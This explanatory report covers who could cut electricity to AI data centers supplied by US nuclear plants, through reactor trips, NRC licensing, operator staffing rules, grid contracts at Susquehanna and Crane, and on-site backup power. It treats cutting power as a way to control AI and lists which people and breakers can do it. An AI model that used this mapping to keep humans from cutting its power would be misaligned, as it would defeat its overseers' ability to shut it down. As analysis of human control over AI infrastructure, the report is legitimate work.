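# Who Can Stop a Nuclear Plant That Supplies a Data Center: Operators, the NRC, Guards and Refueling

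## Background: reactors, licenses and why data centers buy nuclear power

US technology companies are buying electricity from nuclear power plants to supply the data centers where they train and run AI systems. This may affect who could cut off a data center's electricity, because a large US reactor depends on people to an unusual degree. Individually licensed operators control the reactor, and the company that owns or runs it holds a license that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency for civilian reactors, can suspend. Armed guards protect the site, and every 18 to 24 months crews shut the reactor down to replace fuel. Whether the data center stops when the reactor does depends largely on how the two are connected.

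The question comes out of a wider argument about automation. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states have served human interests partly because they cannot function without human participation. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also unintentionally, because the systems run on human labor and thought. If AI takes over that labor, both kinds of influence weaken, and Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become irreversible without any sudden seizure of power by machines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms assumed in this scenario and a similar one.

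A nuclear plant is an unusual case for the argument because federal rules require people in the control room. In most industries, an employer can replace workers as soon as software does the job more cheaply, but a reactor's owner cannot dismiss control room staff on those grounds. How much human control remains at a nuclear plant therefore depends on regulators as well as on the price of software.

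### Why data centers buy nuclear power

The United States has 94 operating reactors, which generate nearly 20 percent of its electricity. That count comes from *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (Peterson Corio, 2026), Google's announcement of an agreement with Constellation Energy, which owns a large fleet of reactors. Google's purchases will finance "uprates" at 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. In an uprate, the owner modernizes turbines, steam generators and digital control systems so that an existing reactor produces more power. The work should add 890 megawatts, about as much as one large new reactor, before the end of 2032, years sooner than anyone could build such a reactor. The contract runs for 20 years, according to *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton, 2026). Less than a week earlier, Constellation had announced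 a 20-year contract with Amazon for a 190-megawatt expansion of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland.

Peterson Corio attributes the Google deal to the growth of its data centers and describes the electricity as firm power, available at all hours. Google is the buyer, but the engineering supports this account. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains that reactors can run for long periods without maintenance outages and produce electricity at a constant rate. This suits data centers, which run day and night.

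The demand has led owners to try to reopen closed plants. ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes three: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa, and Crane in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1. All three shut before their licenses expired, largely because their electricity cost too much. Technology companies have now agreed to pay a premium for power from two of them, Google at Duane Arnold and Microsoft at Crane. To restart a reactor, the owner has to bring nuclear workers back, make sure their training is current, check the equipment and ask regulators to restore the operating license. As of October 2026, no commercial reactor was known to have generated electricity again after decommissioning had begun.

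### How a reactor makes electricity

In a nuclear plant, the fuel heats water to make steam, the steam spins a turbine, and the turbine turns a generator (NRC, *How Does a Nuclear Power Plant Make Electricity?*). Coal plants and many gas plants use the same steam cycle with a different source of heat.

A reactor gets its heat from fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, some of which split more atoms, so the reaction sustains itself. The fuel is uranium dioxide pellets about a centimeter long, stacked inside metal tubes about four meters long. Control rods among the tubes contain materials that absorb neutrons, such as boron, hafnium or silver. Operators start the reactor by pulling the control rods partway out of the core. When the rods are fully in, too few neutrons remain to keep the reaction going.

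Every US nuclear power plant now in commercial service uses light-water reactors. "Light water" is ordinary water, which carries heat away from the fuel and also slows the neutrons down enough to keep the reaction going. There are two designs:

- In a boiling-water reactor, the water boils in the core itself and the steam goes straight to the turbine. The two reactors at Susquehanna, the Pennsylvania plant that sells power to Amazon, are of this type.
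- In a pressurized-water reactor, such as Crane's, a pressure of around 2,000 pounds per square inch keeps the water in the core from boiling. The hot water gives up its heat in a steam generator, where water in a second loop turns to steam.

Both designs depend on the grid for cooling, even in a plant that sends out hundreds of megawatts. The NRC's *Boiling Water Reactors* and *Pressurized Water Reactors* both state that the grid powers the pumps that circulate water through the core. Engineers call this supply offsite power. If it fails, diesel generators at the plant can run a separate set of emergency pumps.

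### Trips and decay heat

A trip, also called a scram, is a sudden shutdown of the reactor, usually by rapid insertion of the control rods. It can start automatically or be started by an operator, according to the NRC's *Scram*. In a pressurized-water reactor, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. A trip cuts the current to the magnets and the rods drop, usually within two to four seconds, according to *SCRAM*, a page on an educational site about nuclear engineering. In a boiling-water reactor, hydraulic drives push the rods up from below.

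The Callaway plant in Missouri had an ordinary trip at 2:47 a.m. on February 15, 2024. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 15, 2024* (2024) records that the unit was at about 100 percent power when the turbine tripped, followed by the reactor. All the control rods went in, power fell to zero, and an auxiliary system began feeding water to the steam generators. The plant then stayed in hot standby, producing no electricity, while its staff managed the remaining heat.

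Operators can stop a reactor manually if the automatic trip fails. The NRC's *Issue 75* reports that they did so twice at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey, on February 22 and 25, 1983. Each time, the protection system sent its signal, but both trip breakers, the switches that cut the current to the rods, stayed closed. Poor maintenance had let the relays that open them wear out. The NRC required changes afterwards.

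A trip stops fission, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the radioactive fragments left by fission, such as cesium-137 and iodine-131, continue to decay whatever the position of the control rods. The National Research Council puts this decay heat at up to about 6 percent of the reactor's licensed power immediately after shutdown, and Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, a handbook text, puts it at roughly 7 percent. Both percentages refer to the reactor's heat output, and a light-water plant converts only about a third of its heat into electricity. A unit that sends 1,000 megawatts to the grid therefore makes around 3,000 megawatts of heat. Just after a trip, it generates no electricity but still makes some 180 to 210 megawatts of heat.

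Decay heat falls fast at first, dropping below 1 percent of full power within a day, according to the nuclear engineer Touran (2011). Cooling is still crucial for the first few days, and the fuel needs some cooling for years. Most cooling pumps run on alternating current from the grid or the diesel generators. Some boiling-water reactors also have a pump driven by steam from the decay heat, with battery-powered valve controls. This pump can keep cooling the fuel for a while if all other power is lost.

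The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, showed what happens when cooling is not restored in time. The earthquake cut offsite power and the diesel generators started as designed, but the tsunami then flooded their switchgear. Without alternating current, the valves and pumps that should have removed heat from units 1 to 3 did not work. Although fission had already stopped in those reactors, their fuel overheated and reacted with steam to make large amounts of hydrogen.

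The main complication in switching off a reactor is that the plant still needs trained staff and electricity after a trip, when it uses power instead of selling it. Nobody could safely stop a reactor by cutting every power line into the site or by sending all the workers home.

### The company, the operators, the regulator and the customer

An operating license is the NRC's permission to run a particular reactor under particular conditions, and the company that holds it is the licensee. Talen Energy is the licensee that runs Susquehanna, and Constellation owns Crane. Some license conditions are specific to the plant, including its technical specifications, which limit how the reactor may run and define which jobs on a shift need a licensed person.

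Other conditions apply to all plants. *Conditions of licenses*, section 50.54 of the federal regulations on energy, is a long list of duties, nearly all of which are conditions of every power reactor's operating license. If a plant has extended its original term, its renewed license contains the conditions of section 50.54 "whether stated therein or not," according to *Continuation of CLB and conditions of renewed license*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. (CLB stands for current licensing basis, the body of requirements that applies to a given plant.) One of the duties in section 50.54 is to keep licensed people in the control room.

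In 2026 the NRC added Part 53, another route to a license for new reactors. Every license issued under Part 53 is also subject to the Atomic Energy Act and to the NRC's rules and orders, according to *Specific terms and conditions of licenses*, in the Code of Federal Regulations.

An operator is a person, not a company. *Operators' Licenses*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a reactor's controls as the apparatus whose manipulation "directly affects the reactivity or power level of the reactor," where reactivity is, roughly, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away. At today's large plants, anyone who manipulates the controls needs an individual NRC license. The main exceptions are trainees, who may do it under the direction and in the presence of a licensed operator, and people who move fuel under a senior operator's eye. A senior operator holds a license both to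 manipulate the controls and to direct other operators. (The regulation itself uses "licensee" for the individual and "facility licensee" for the company, which can trip up a reader coming to it from the industry's usual vocabulary.)

To get an operator's license, candidates must pass a written examination, an operating test and a medical examination, which they must repeat every two years. In training, they must carry out at least five significant manipulations that affect reactivity or power, either on the reactor itself or on a simulator modeled on an actual plant. The company must also certify that it needs the person for the job. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses* for operators sets conditions that bind operators whether or not their licenses state them. These requirements make operators hard to replace at short notice and tie them closely to their employer and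 the NRC, either of which can take them off the job.

The NRC licenses the company and the operators, writes the rules for both, and can issue orders to either, but its employees do not run reactors. Its purpose is narrower than its powers might suggest. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations lets the agency impose extra requirements on operators to protect health and to minimize danger to life or property. The regulation was plainly not written with dangers from a customer's computers, rather than the reactor, in mind, and it is unclear whether they could ever count.

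Finally, the customer buys the plant's output, which requires no NRC license and gives it no right to operate the controls. Its influence is financial. Peterson Corio describes Google as the anchor customer whose long-term payments give Constellation the certainty to invest. Google is also a supplier, as Constellation is deploying Google's AI agents across its core operations to speed up the planning of uprates, streamline construction and optimize plant output. This brings AI into the business of running nuclear plants, but advising on output is different from moving a control rod, which a person needs a license to do by hand.

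### Ability, authority and effect

People who talk about "shutting down" a nuclear-powered data center tend to confuse the physical ability to stop the reactor with the legal authority to order it stopped, and both with the effect on the data center.

Anyone who can make the control rods go in has the physical ability to trip a reactor. The operators on shift at Salem had that ability and used it when the automatic system failed. But operators aren't entitled to trip a reactor for any reason they like, and one who stopped a healthy reactor to make a point about AI would very likely be acting without authority.

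The NRC can order a plant to shut down, but it cannot insert the reactor's control rods remotely. It relies on the company to obey the order and on licensed operators to carry it out. This hardly matters in ordinary times, because a company that defied the NRC would risk its whole business. It would matter more in an emergency if minutes counted or the people receiving the order doubted that it was genuine.

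Neither determines the effect on the data center. Many of these deals are power purchase agreements, long-term contracts for a plant's output that don't require a direct line between the plant and the buyer. Google's contract with Constellation adds capacity to PJM's grid, which draws on many plants to serve 67 million people across 13 states and Washington, DC. If one of the 11 reactors tripped, PJM would lose a supplier, but Google's computers might well keep running on electricity from other plants.

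## What happens to the data center when its reactor stops

A reactor trip stops a data center only if the data center has no other source of electricity. Most nuclear contracts signed by technology companies, like Google's with Constellation, leave the data center on the public grid. The main exception is a data center that draws power directly from the nuclear plant, as Amazon's campus beside Susquehanna did at first.

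### Three ways to buy a reactor's power

In behind-the-meter supply, a line carries power from the nuclear plant to the data center without passing through the meter where the plant's power enters the grid. While the reactor runs, part of the plant's power goes to the data center and the rest goes to the grid. When the reactor stops, the data center's supply depends on protective relays, which open circuit breakers automatically. If the data center is allowed to use the grid as a backup, power can flow in through the plant's switchyard, where the generators and transmission lines meet, and the computers keep running. If it isn't, the relays disconnect the data center, which must then run on its own batteries and generators.

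In front-of-the-meter supply, all of the plant's output goes into the grid and the data center takes its power from the local utility. If the two are neighbors, much of the data center's current may still come from the reactor, because more current flows along paths with lower impedance. After the reactor trips, current from other plants reaches the same substation over the same lines without anyone having to throw a switch.

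A power purchase agreement on its own determines only who pays whom. The reactor's owner feeds electricity into the grid in one place, the buyer takes electricity out in another, perhaps hundreds of miles away, and the two companies match the amounts on paper. If the reactor trips, the bill may change because somebody has to pay for replacement power, but the data center keeps drawing on a mixture of plants, as it did before. Many front-of-the-meter customers also have this kind of contract, including Amazon at Susquehanna.

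### Susquehanna: from a direct line to the grid

Talen originally meant to supply Amazon directly. In March 2024 it announced that it had sold Amazon the Cumulus data center campus, next to the plant, for $650 million. Amazon could buy up to 960 megawatts from the reactors, according to S&P Global. Talen executive Cole Muller told investors that the power would reach the campus "without using the grid."

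To supply the data center directly, Talen had to change its interconnection service agreement, the contract with PJM and the local transmission owner that governs how the plant connects to the grid. An earlier amendment allowed 300 megawatts of direct supply. In June 2024, PJM asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, to accept an amendment raising the limit to 480 megawatts.

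American Electric Power and Exelon, which own utilities in PJM, protested to FERC that the larger arrangement would shift between $58 million and $140 million a year in transmission costs to other customers, S&P Global reported. They also argued that the campus would probably still need the wider grid if Susquehanna had an outage. If the companies were right, the data center would have kept running through a trip, on a grid it was not fully paying for. If the campus never used the grid, as Talen said, a complete stop at the plant would have cut off its outside supply.

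FERC rejected the amendment on November 1, 2024, by two votes to one. The majority found that PJM had not shown why this agreement needed special terms instead of PJM's standard form. Commissioner Mark Christie gave a broader reason, saying that such arrangements could have "huge ramifications for both grid reliability and consumer costs," according to Power Technology. Talen replied that the decision would discourage economic development in Pennsylvania, Ohio and New Jersey. FERC upheld the rejection on rehearing, according to RTO Insider's news page *Susquehanna Nuclear Plant*.

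The 300 megawatts of direct supply remained in place, but Talen could not build a 960-megawatt campus on that basis. In June 2025 it signed a different contract to provide Amazon with 1,920 megawatts through 2042, reaching the full amount no later than 2032 (Talen Energy, 2025). Cozen O'Connor (2025), a law firm that advised Talen, valued the contract at about $18 billion over 17 years. Under this contract, Susquehanna feeds the PJM grid, Talen acts as Amazon's retail electricity supplier, and PPL Electric Utilities, the local utility, delivers the power. The electricity can go to the campus or to other Amazon sites in Pennsylvania. Utility Dive reported that Talen said this structure needed no approval from FERC.

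The new contract is twice the size of the old one and gives the reactor operators much less control over the data center. Susquehanna's two units can produce 2,494 megawatts, or roughly 1,250 each, so the full contract exceeds what either unit can produce alone. If one unit tripped, a fully built campus on a direct line with no backup would be about 670 megawatts short. On the grid, other plants make up the difference. FERC's rejection of the earlier agreement pushed Amazon toward the grid arrangement, though its reasons had nothing to do with control over AI.

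In June 2025, Talen announced that the changeover would happen in the spring of 2026, when work on the transmission lines would coincide with a refueling outage. POWER Magazine reported that the campus would stay on the 300-megawatt direct supply until then. Talen Energy's annual report for 2025 gave a later schedule, with the transition starting after the spring 2026 work and finishing in the spring of 2027. In late 2026, the campus should therefore be partway through the change and may still get some of its power over the direct connection.

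Talen Energy (2025) told investors in November 2025 that the campus had electricity and that construction was moving fast. Talen executives reported in the *TLN Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that Unit 1 had just rejoined the grid after refueling and that sales to Amazon were still ramping up. The company's November 2026 release, *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026), still counts the Amazon contract among Talen's long-term earnings.

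### New rules for data centers beside power plants

When FERC rejected the agreement, it did not decide how PJM should handle later ones. On December 18, 2025, FERC ruled that PJM's rules were unjust and unreasonable because they did not set clear rates and conditions for large customers located at power plants. It ordered PJM to write new rules and offer several new kinds of transmission service.

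The services differ in how much help a data center can expect from the grid when its reactor stops:

- With firm contract demand service, the customer reserves a fixed number of megawatts, and PJM plans the grid so that it can deliver them. A data center of 500 megawatts that reserved 200 could draw 200 after a trip and would have to find or give up the other 300.
- Non-firm contract demand service also has a fixed ceiling, but PJM can curtail the supply when the grid is short.
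- Interim non-firm service lets a customer start taking power before the utility has finished the grid upgrades that full service would require. Again, PJM can curtail it.

A data center behind the meter could therefore keep running when the reactor trips if it paid for enough firm service. One with cheaper, interruptible service would depend on both the operators in the reactor's control room and the dispatchers at PJM. The dispatchers would matter most on a very hot or very cold day, when the loss of a large plant could cause a power shortage and lead PJM to curtail the data center.

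FERC and PJM were still working on these rules in May 2026, when an analyst asked on Talen's earnings call whether customers were comfortable going ahead before they were final. Muller, by then the company's chief financial officer, said customers wanted grid connections as soon as possible and were not waiting for any particular milestone. In August, according to Talen Energy (2026), chief executive Mac McFarland told investors that a grid-connected site was cheaper, more reliable and more durable than any behind-the-meter solution. Talen has an interest in saying so, because this is what it now sells. But two years earlier it had tried hard to supply power behind the meter, and Talen Energy's marketing page *Powering Data* still offers both arrangements.

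### Crane and the other contracts with existing plants

In September 2024, Microsoft and Constellation announced a 20-year contract under which Microsoft will buy the output of the Crane nuclear plant, about 835 megawatts, to match the electricity used by Microsoft's data centers in PJM. The power will go into the grid, as the contract never involved a direct line to the data centers. The plant's restart needs NRC approval, and Constellation plans it for 2027.

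Crane's main electrical problem has been delivering its power to the grid. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) explains that PJM agreed to reconnect the plant from 2027 but found that the grid might not be ready to carry all of its output safely until after 2030. To get around the delay, Constellation looked to Eddystone, another of its Pennsylvania plants, where two 380-megawatt units held capacity interconnection rights. A plant with these rights can count on the grid to deliver its power when demand is highest, and can earn money in PJM's capacity market by promising to be available.

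The Eddystone units were due to close in 2025, but Energy Secretary Chris Wright kept them open with a series of emergency orders. Constellation argued that the units could obey those orders without the rights, and on March 31, 2026, it asked FERC for a waiver to transfer the rights to Crane. FERC agreed on June 1. The transfer covers 760 megawatts, about 91 percent of Crane's planned output, and FERC found that it could help Crane operate fully before the end of 2030.

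A reactor trip at Crane would not cut off power to Microsoft's data centers. They already run on power from the rest of the grid while Crane produces nothing, and they would continue to do so.

The deals of autumn 2026 follow the same pattern. Amazon's agreement for Calvert Cliffs covers 690 megawatts, only 190 of them from a planned expansion, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026). The plant already produces 1,790 megawatts. A separate retail agreement covers supply to Amazon's operations across PJM, so the contract does not tie any one data center to the plant's two reactors. Google's deal with Constellation is spread across 11 reactors in three states.

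Meta has bought more power from existing reactors than any of these companies has in a single deal. In June 2025 it signed a 20-year contract with Constellation for the output of the Clinton plant in Illinois, about 1,121 megawatts, beginning in 2027. In January 2026 it agreed to buy 2,176 megawatts from Vistra's Perry and Davis-Besse plants in Ohio, plus 433 megawatts from uprates at those two and at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. All four plants continue to supply the grid. (Meta, Amazon and Google have also signed contracts for new reactor designs, some of which could end up with closer connections to their customers.)

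More such deals are likely. PSEG, which runs the Salem plant, is looking for data center customers and planning a 200-megawatt uprate (Howland, 2026, *PSEG Power plans 200-MW nuclear uprate as company eyes data center deals*). The same article reports that one of Salem's units faces an extended outage because of degraded equipment. An outage like that would be very serious for a data center supplied only by that unit, but the effect on a customer connected to the grid would be mostly financial.

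### Why a large reactor cannot run a data center alone

Today's large US reactors cannot run for long without the grid, so a company cannot avoid the problem by having one reactor feed one data center in a self-contained system, which engineers call an island. The reactors' licenses require a working grid connection, and their equipment is poorly suited to the sudden loss of a customer.

The licensing obstacle is the requirement for offsite power. The NRC's general design criteria, in an appendix to Part 50 of its regulations, call for two physically independent circuits between the transmission network and the plant's own electrical system. The oldest plants, including Crane, predate the final text, but their licenses contain similar requirements. A plant's technical specifications limit how long it may run without those circuits. Under the NRC's standard version, if both circuits fail and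 the operators cannot restore one within 24 hours, they must start shutting the reactor down, even if it is running normally and every emergency diesel generator is ready.

The reason is decay heat. The NRC doesn't want a stopped plant to rely only on its own generators to power cooling. In an island, a trip would take away the plant's main source of electricity just when it needed power.

The mechanical obstacle is balance. On any electrical system, generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. If consumption suddenly drops, the turbine has less to push against and speeds up, and the frequency of the current rises above its normal 60 hertz. On a large grid, thousands of spinning machines share the disturbance. In an island, one machine takes all of it. Until the turbine's valves respond, the frequency changes at a rate of approximately

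f × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the mismatch between generation and consumption, S is the generator's rated power, and H is its inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning parts could supply that rated power. Suppose a generator of 1,250 megawatts with an inertia constant of five seconds loses 250 megawatts of load. The frequency then rises by 60 × 250 / (2 × 5 × 1,250), or 1.2 hertz every second. Protective equipment usually disconnects a large turbine when the frequency is only a few hertz from normal, so there is very little time to act.

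Computers can easily cause a mismatch of that size. In a large training run, thousands of AI chips start and pause together, and data centers can also disconnect themselves. On July 10, 2024, after a fault on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia, about 1,500 megawatts of data center load left the grid within moments. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that the data centers' own equipment had switched them to backup power after a series of brief voltage dips. The grid absorbed the change with a small rise in frequency. A reactor supplying only those data centers, with no connection to the grid, would have lost its whole load.

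A sudden loss of full load automatically shuts down most large US reactors. When the turbine's valves close, many boiling-water reactors can send only about a quarter of the steam around the turbine to the condenser, so above a certain power level the protection system inserts the control rods. Some plants abroad, notably in France, can usually drop to the few percent of power they need for their own equipment and wait for the grid to return. They use this ability in emergencies, not to supply a single customer from day to day.

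### Backup power at the data center

Most data centers have two layers of backup power. The first is an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that takes over within milliseconds and usually lasts five to 15 minutes. The batteries carry the load until the second layer, diesel generators, starts, which typically takes less than a minute. The generators can run as long as they have fuel. Operators commonly store enough for one or two days and arrange for tanker trucks to bring more.

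A few AI sites also have gas turbines or gas engines. xAI installed turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis because it wanted power sooner than the grid could provide it. Gas arrives by pipeline, so a data center with enough on-site generation might run for weeks without the grid or the reactor. Stopping the reactor would have very little effect on such a data center.

Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it had left out on-site generators and uninterruptible power supplies for the AI chips at its Fairwater site in Atlanta because the local grid was reliable enough. AI training is easier to interrupt than a bank's payment system because the software saves its progress at intervals, and operators can restart from the last saved point after a power cut. A site like this would shut down almost at once if it lost its grid feed, while an older cloud data center with less computing power might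 keep running for days.

Diesel is also hard to supply at the scale of the newest campuses. A large generator burns around 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour, so 300 megawatts of load needs about 21,000 gallons an hour, or half a million gallons a day, which is nearly 60 tanker loads. The full 1,920 megawatts of Amazon's contract would need about 3.2 million gallons a day. A company is unlikely to keep that up for long, and would probably turn off most of its computers to save fuel for the important ones.

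### If both Susquehanna units tripped at full power

Suppose both units trip together while producing their full 2,494 megawatts. This would be rare, because most trips affect only one unit. Susquehanna Nuclear's *Scheduled Refueling and Maintenance Outage for Susquehanna Steam Electric Station Unit 2* also describes one reactor running while workers refuel the other. Still, a double trip most clearly shows what the data center gets from the plant.

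The table compares a 300-megawatt campus on a direct line with no right to use the grid, a 1,920-megawatt campus in front of the meter, and a distant data center with only a power purchase agreement. It assumes that the cause of the shutdown is inside the plant, the transmission lines still work, and the first campus has batteries and a day's worth of diesel for its whole load.

| Time after the trip | Direct line, no grid service | Front of the meter | Power purchase agreement only |
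|---|---|---|---|
| One second | Relays disconnect the campus; batteries carry 300 MW | Other plants supply the campus; a voltage dip may move some buildings to batteries | No noticeable change |
| One minute | Diesel generators take over from the batteries | Other plants raise their output; any buildings on backup stay there until they reconnect | No noticeable change |
| One hour | Diesels have burned about 21,000 gallons | Normal grid supply, unless PJM is short of power | Normal grid supply |
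| One day | About 500,000 gallons burned; the campus needs deliveries, a restarted reactor or a grid connection | Normal grid supply, probably at a higher wholesale price | Normal grid supply |

If both reactors trip, the campus on the direct line has about a day before it loses power. People could shorten that time by stopping the diesel generators or turning away the fuel trucks, but the reactor operators control neither. If the campus had a right to backup power from the grid, which the two protesting utilities thought it would need in practice, the outcome would be much closer to the one in the second column.

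If the data center is connected in front of the meter, whether it keeps its power depends on whether the grid can absorb the loss of the reactor. Susquehanna's two units supply about 2,500 megawatts, or about 1.4 percent of the roughly 182,000 megawatts of generating capacity that PJM dispatches. PJM is part of the Eastern Interconnection, a much larger network that covers most of the eastern United States and Canada. Suddenly losing 2,500 megawatts would lower the network's frequency by roughly a tenth of a hertz, to about 59.9 hertz. Automatic disconnection of customers does not begin until roughly 59.5 hertz. Reserve plants would make up the shortfall over the following minutes, although losing both units at once is more than PJM's fastest reserves normally have to cover.

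The part of PJM around Susquehanna, called the PPL zone, also has spare generating capacity. Talen's executives told investors in August 2026 that the zone has twice as much capacity as load. Its load peaks at around 7,000 megawatts, so by that measure it would have about 11,500 megawatts of capacity left if both reactors tripped. Peak demand with a full-sized Amazon campus added would be a little under 9,000 megawatts. The margin could disappear in a severe cold spell, when gas plants fail as well, and it will shrink as other data centers open in the area.

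If the fault that tripped the reactors was in the switchyard or on the transmission lines, it might also cut off a neighboring data center, whatever its contract, and leave it running on batteries and diesel generators. A data center elsewhere in PJM would still be largely unaffected.

Since stopping the reactors would leave a grid-connected campus running, anyone who wanted to cut its power would have to go to the people who control the grid feed. Four organizations could play a part at Susquehanna:

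- Amazon's own staff can open the breakers inside the campus. They are also the only ones who can easily shut down the batteries and diesels.
- PPL Electric Utilities delivers the power. Its control room can open breakers at a substation remotely, within seconds. Its authority is narrower than its ability, and mostly covers safety, grid emergencies and breaches of the terms of service, under the supervision of Pennsylvania's utility commission.
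- PJM can order PPL to reduce load in an emergency. It does not operate the breakers itself, and it normally asks for a number of megawatts and leaves the utility to choose the customers.
- Talen can stop selling to Amazon, if the contract allows it, but that would not stop the current. Pennsylvania customers who lose their retail supplier move to default service from the local utility.

A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires very large new customers to install equipment that lets the utility disconnect them remotely when the grid operator has to shed load. This requirement applies to grid emergencies, so it would not cover a dangerous AI system unless the system threatened the power supply.

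It would be safer to cut power to the campus by opening breakers on its own feeder, beyond the point where it branches off from the lines that serve the plant. Opening the breakers on the lines into Susquehanna's switchyard just after both reactors have tripped would leave the reactors dependent on emergency diesel generators.

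## The control room: who must be there and what they can do

The operators in the control room have the most direct control over a reactor. While the reactor runs, NRC rules require at least two licensed people in the room at Crane and three at Susquehanna. Any of them can trip a reactor in seconds. Keeping the reactor off is much harder, because their employer can restart it with other operators.

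### The staffing rule

The requirements are in paragraphs (i) to (m) of section 50.54, the list of duties that come with every power reactor's operating license. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, they stood as follows in June 2026:

- Under paragraph (i), the company may not let anyone manipulate the controls except a licensed operator or senior operator. The only exceptions are the ones for trainees and fuel handlers.
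- Paragraph (j) covers equipment that is not part of the controls but can still change the reactor's power. Workers may use it only with the knowledge and consent of the licensed person at the controls. For example, shutting off a feedwater heater sends colder water toward the reactor, which usually raises its power.
- Under paragraph (k), an operator or senior operator must be at the controls at all times while the reactor operates.
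- Under paragraph (l), anyone who directs the operators' licensed work must hold a senior operator's license. A plant manager without one may run the business but may not direct an operator at the controls.
- Paragraph (m) sets the size of the shift. It also requires a senior operator in the control room whenever the reactor is running, in addition to a licensed person at the controls of each unit that has fuel in it. If workers are moving fuel in the core, another senior operator must supervise them and do nothing else.

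An older copy of the rule, *§ 50.54 Conditions of licenses*, has the same staffing numbers. Those numbers were probably still in force in late October 2026, when the NRC adopted a rule on test data from government reactor projects. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), this was the agency's first major change to its reactor regulations under a 2025 executive order on faster licensing. More changes may follow from a 553-page proposal described in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026).

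The accident at Three Mile Island led to the stricter part of paragraph (m). Early on March 28, 1979, Unit 2, which stands beside the reactor now called Crane, lost its feedwater and tripped. A relief valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted. When the alarms started, two operators were in the control room. The shift supervisor, who covered both units, was in an adjoining office, and Unit 2's foreman was in the turbine building dealing with a blocked pipe.

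The older part of paragraph (m) requires the senior operator only to be on call during normal operation, and after the accident the NRC no longer thought this was enough. It issued interim staffing criteria in 1980 and made them a regulation in July 1983, with a deadline of January 1, 1984. A senior operator at the panel might not have prevented the accident, since investigators also found serious faults in the training, procedures and instruments.

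### How many people a shift needs

The minimum staffing depends on how many reactors a site has, how many are running and how many control rooms they use. Crane has one reactor, which the NRC's *Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center* page lists under its own docket. The damaged Unit 2 next door has a different owner and no license to operate. Susquehanna's two units share one control room.

| Plant | Senior operators on site | Operators on site |
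|---|---|---|
| Crane, running | 2 | 2 |
| Crane, in cold shutdown or refueling | 1 | 1 |
| Susquehanna, one or both units running | 2 | 3 |
| Susquehanna, neither unit running | 1 | 2 |

If Susquehanna had two control rooms, it would need three senior operators and four operators with both units running. The crew stays the same size when one unit is being refueled and the other is running.

In the table, a reactor counts as operating unless it is in cold shutdown or refueling. A reactor in hot standby, like Callaway's after its trip in February 2024, therefore still needs its full crew. The lower staffing numbers apply only after the crew has cooled the reactor to cold shutdown, which usually takes many hours.

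These are only the licensed posts. A real shift also includes equipment operators out in the plant, a fire brigade, radiation and chemistry technicians, and an engineering adviser, another post that the NRC introduced after Three Mile Island. The company cannot fill the licensed posts from this larger group unless its members hold licenses. (New reactors under Part 53 will follow a staffing plan approved for each plant instead of a fixed table, under eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*.)

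### How long a reduced staff could last

Susquehanna has to fill five posts for all 168 hours of the week, which comes to 840 hours of licensed work. Part 26 of the NRC's regulations limits each operator to 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. Many plants also keep each operator to an average of 54 hours a week over periods of up to six weeks.

If each person works the weekly maximum of 72 hours, the plant needs 840 / 72, or 12 people. At the long-run average of 54 hours, it needs 840 / 54, or 16. At least seven of the 16 must be senior operators, who can also fill an operator's post. Crane has four posts and 672 hours to cover, so it needs 10 people at 72 hours each and 13 at 54.

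The smaller crew could not keep working for long. If an operator who has been working 45 hours a week works 72 hours a week for two weeks, the six-week average reaches (4 × 45 + 2 × 72) / 6 = 54 hours, and the operator has to work fewer hours. Even the larger crew leaves no room for illness, holidays or training, so plants normally have five or six full crews and keep one in training.

A plant therefore has many more license holders than the minimum, including instructors and managers who once worked on shift. If Susquehanna had 60, 45 of them would have to stay away to leave it with fewer than the 16 it needs in the long run. A small group of operators who refused to work would cause overtime and inconvenience but would not stop the reactors.

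Some of the 60 would not be ready to work on the first day. To keep a license active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. But to reactivate a license, an operator needs only 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction and the company's certification that their qualifications are current. A company that expected a strike could have its managers ready within a week.

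### When too few operators turn up

The staffing table allows temporary shortfalls under each plant's technical specifications. The NRC's standard specifications give the company two hours to cover an unexpected absence, such as an operator falling ill on duty, if it acts immediately to find a replacement. In practice, the outgoing operator usually stays until the replacement arrives.

After two hours, the company is violating its license. The standard specification sets no deadline for shutting down the reactor in this case, although it does when a plant loses its offsite power circuits. The company can find a replacement, ask the NRC for temporary relief or shut the reactor down, and it has strong financial reasons to try the first two. The NRC would be much less tolerant if the control room were empty or the operators inattentive. In 1987 it shut Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning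 that operators had been sleeping on duty.

If everyone walked out, the reactor would keep running at first. Its automatic systems would hold it fairly steady, perhaps for hours, until some reading drifted far enough to trigger an automatic shutdown. Someone would then have to manage the decay heat, so some people would need to stay even during a complete strike.

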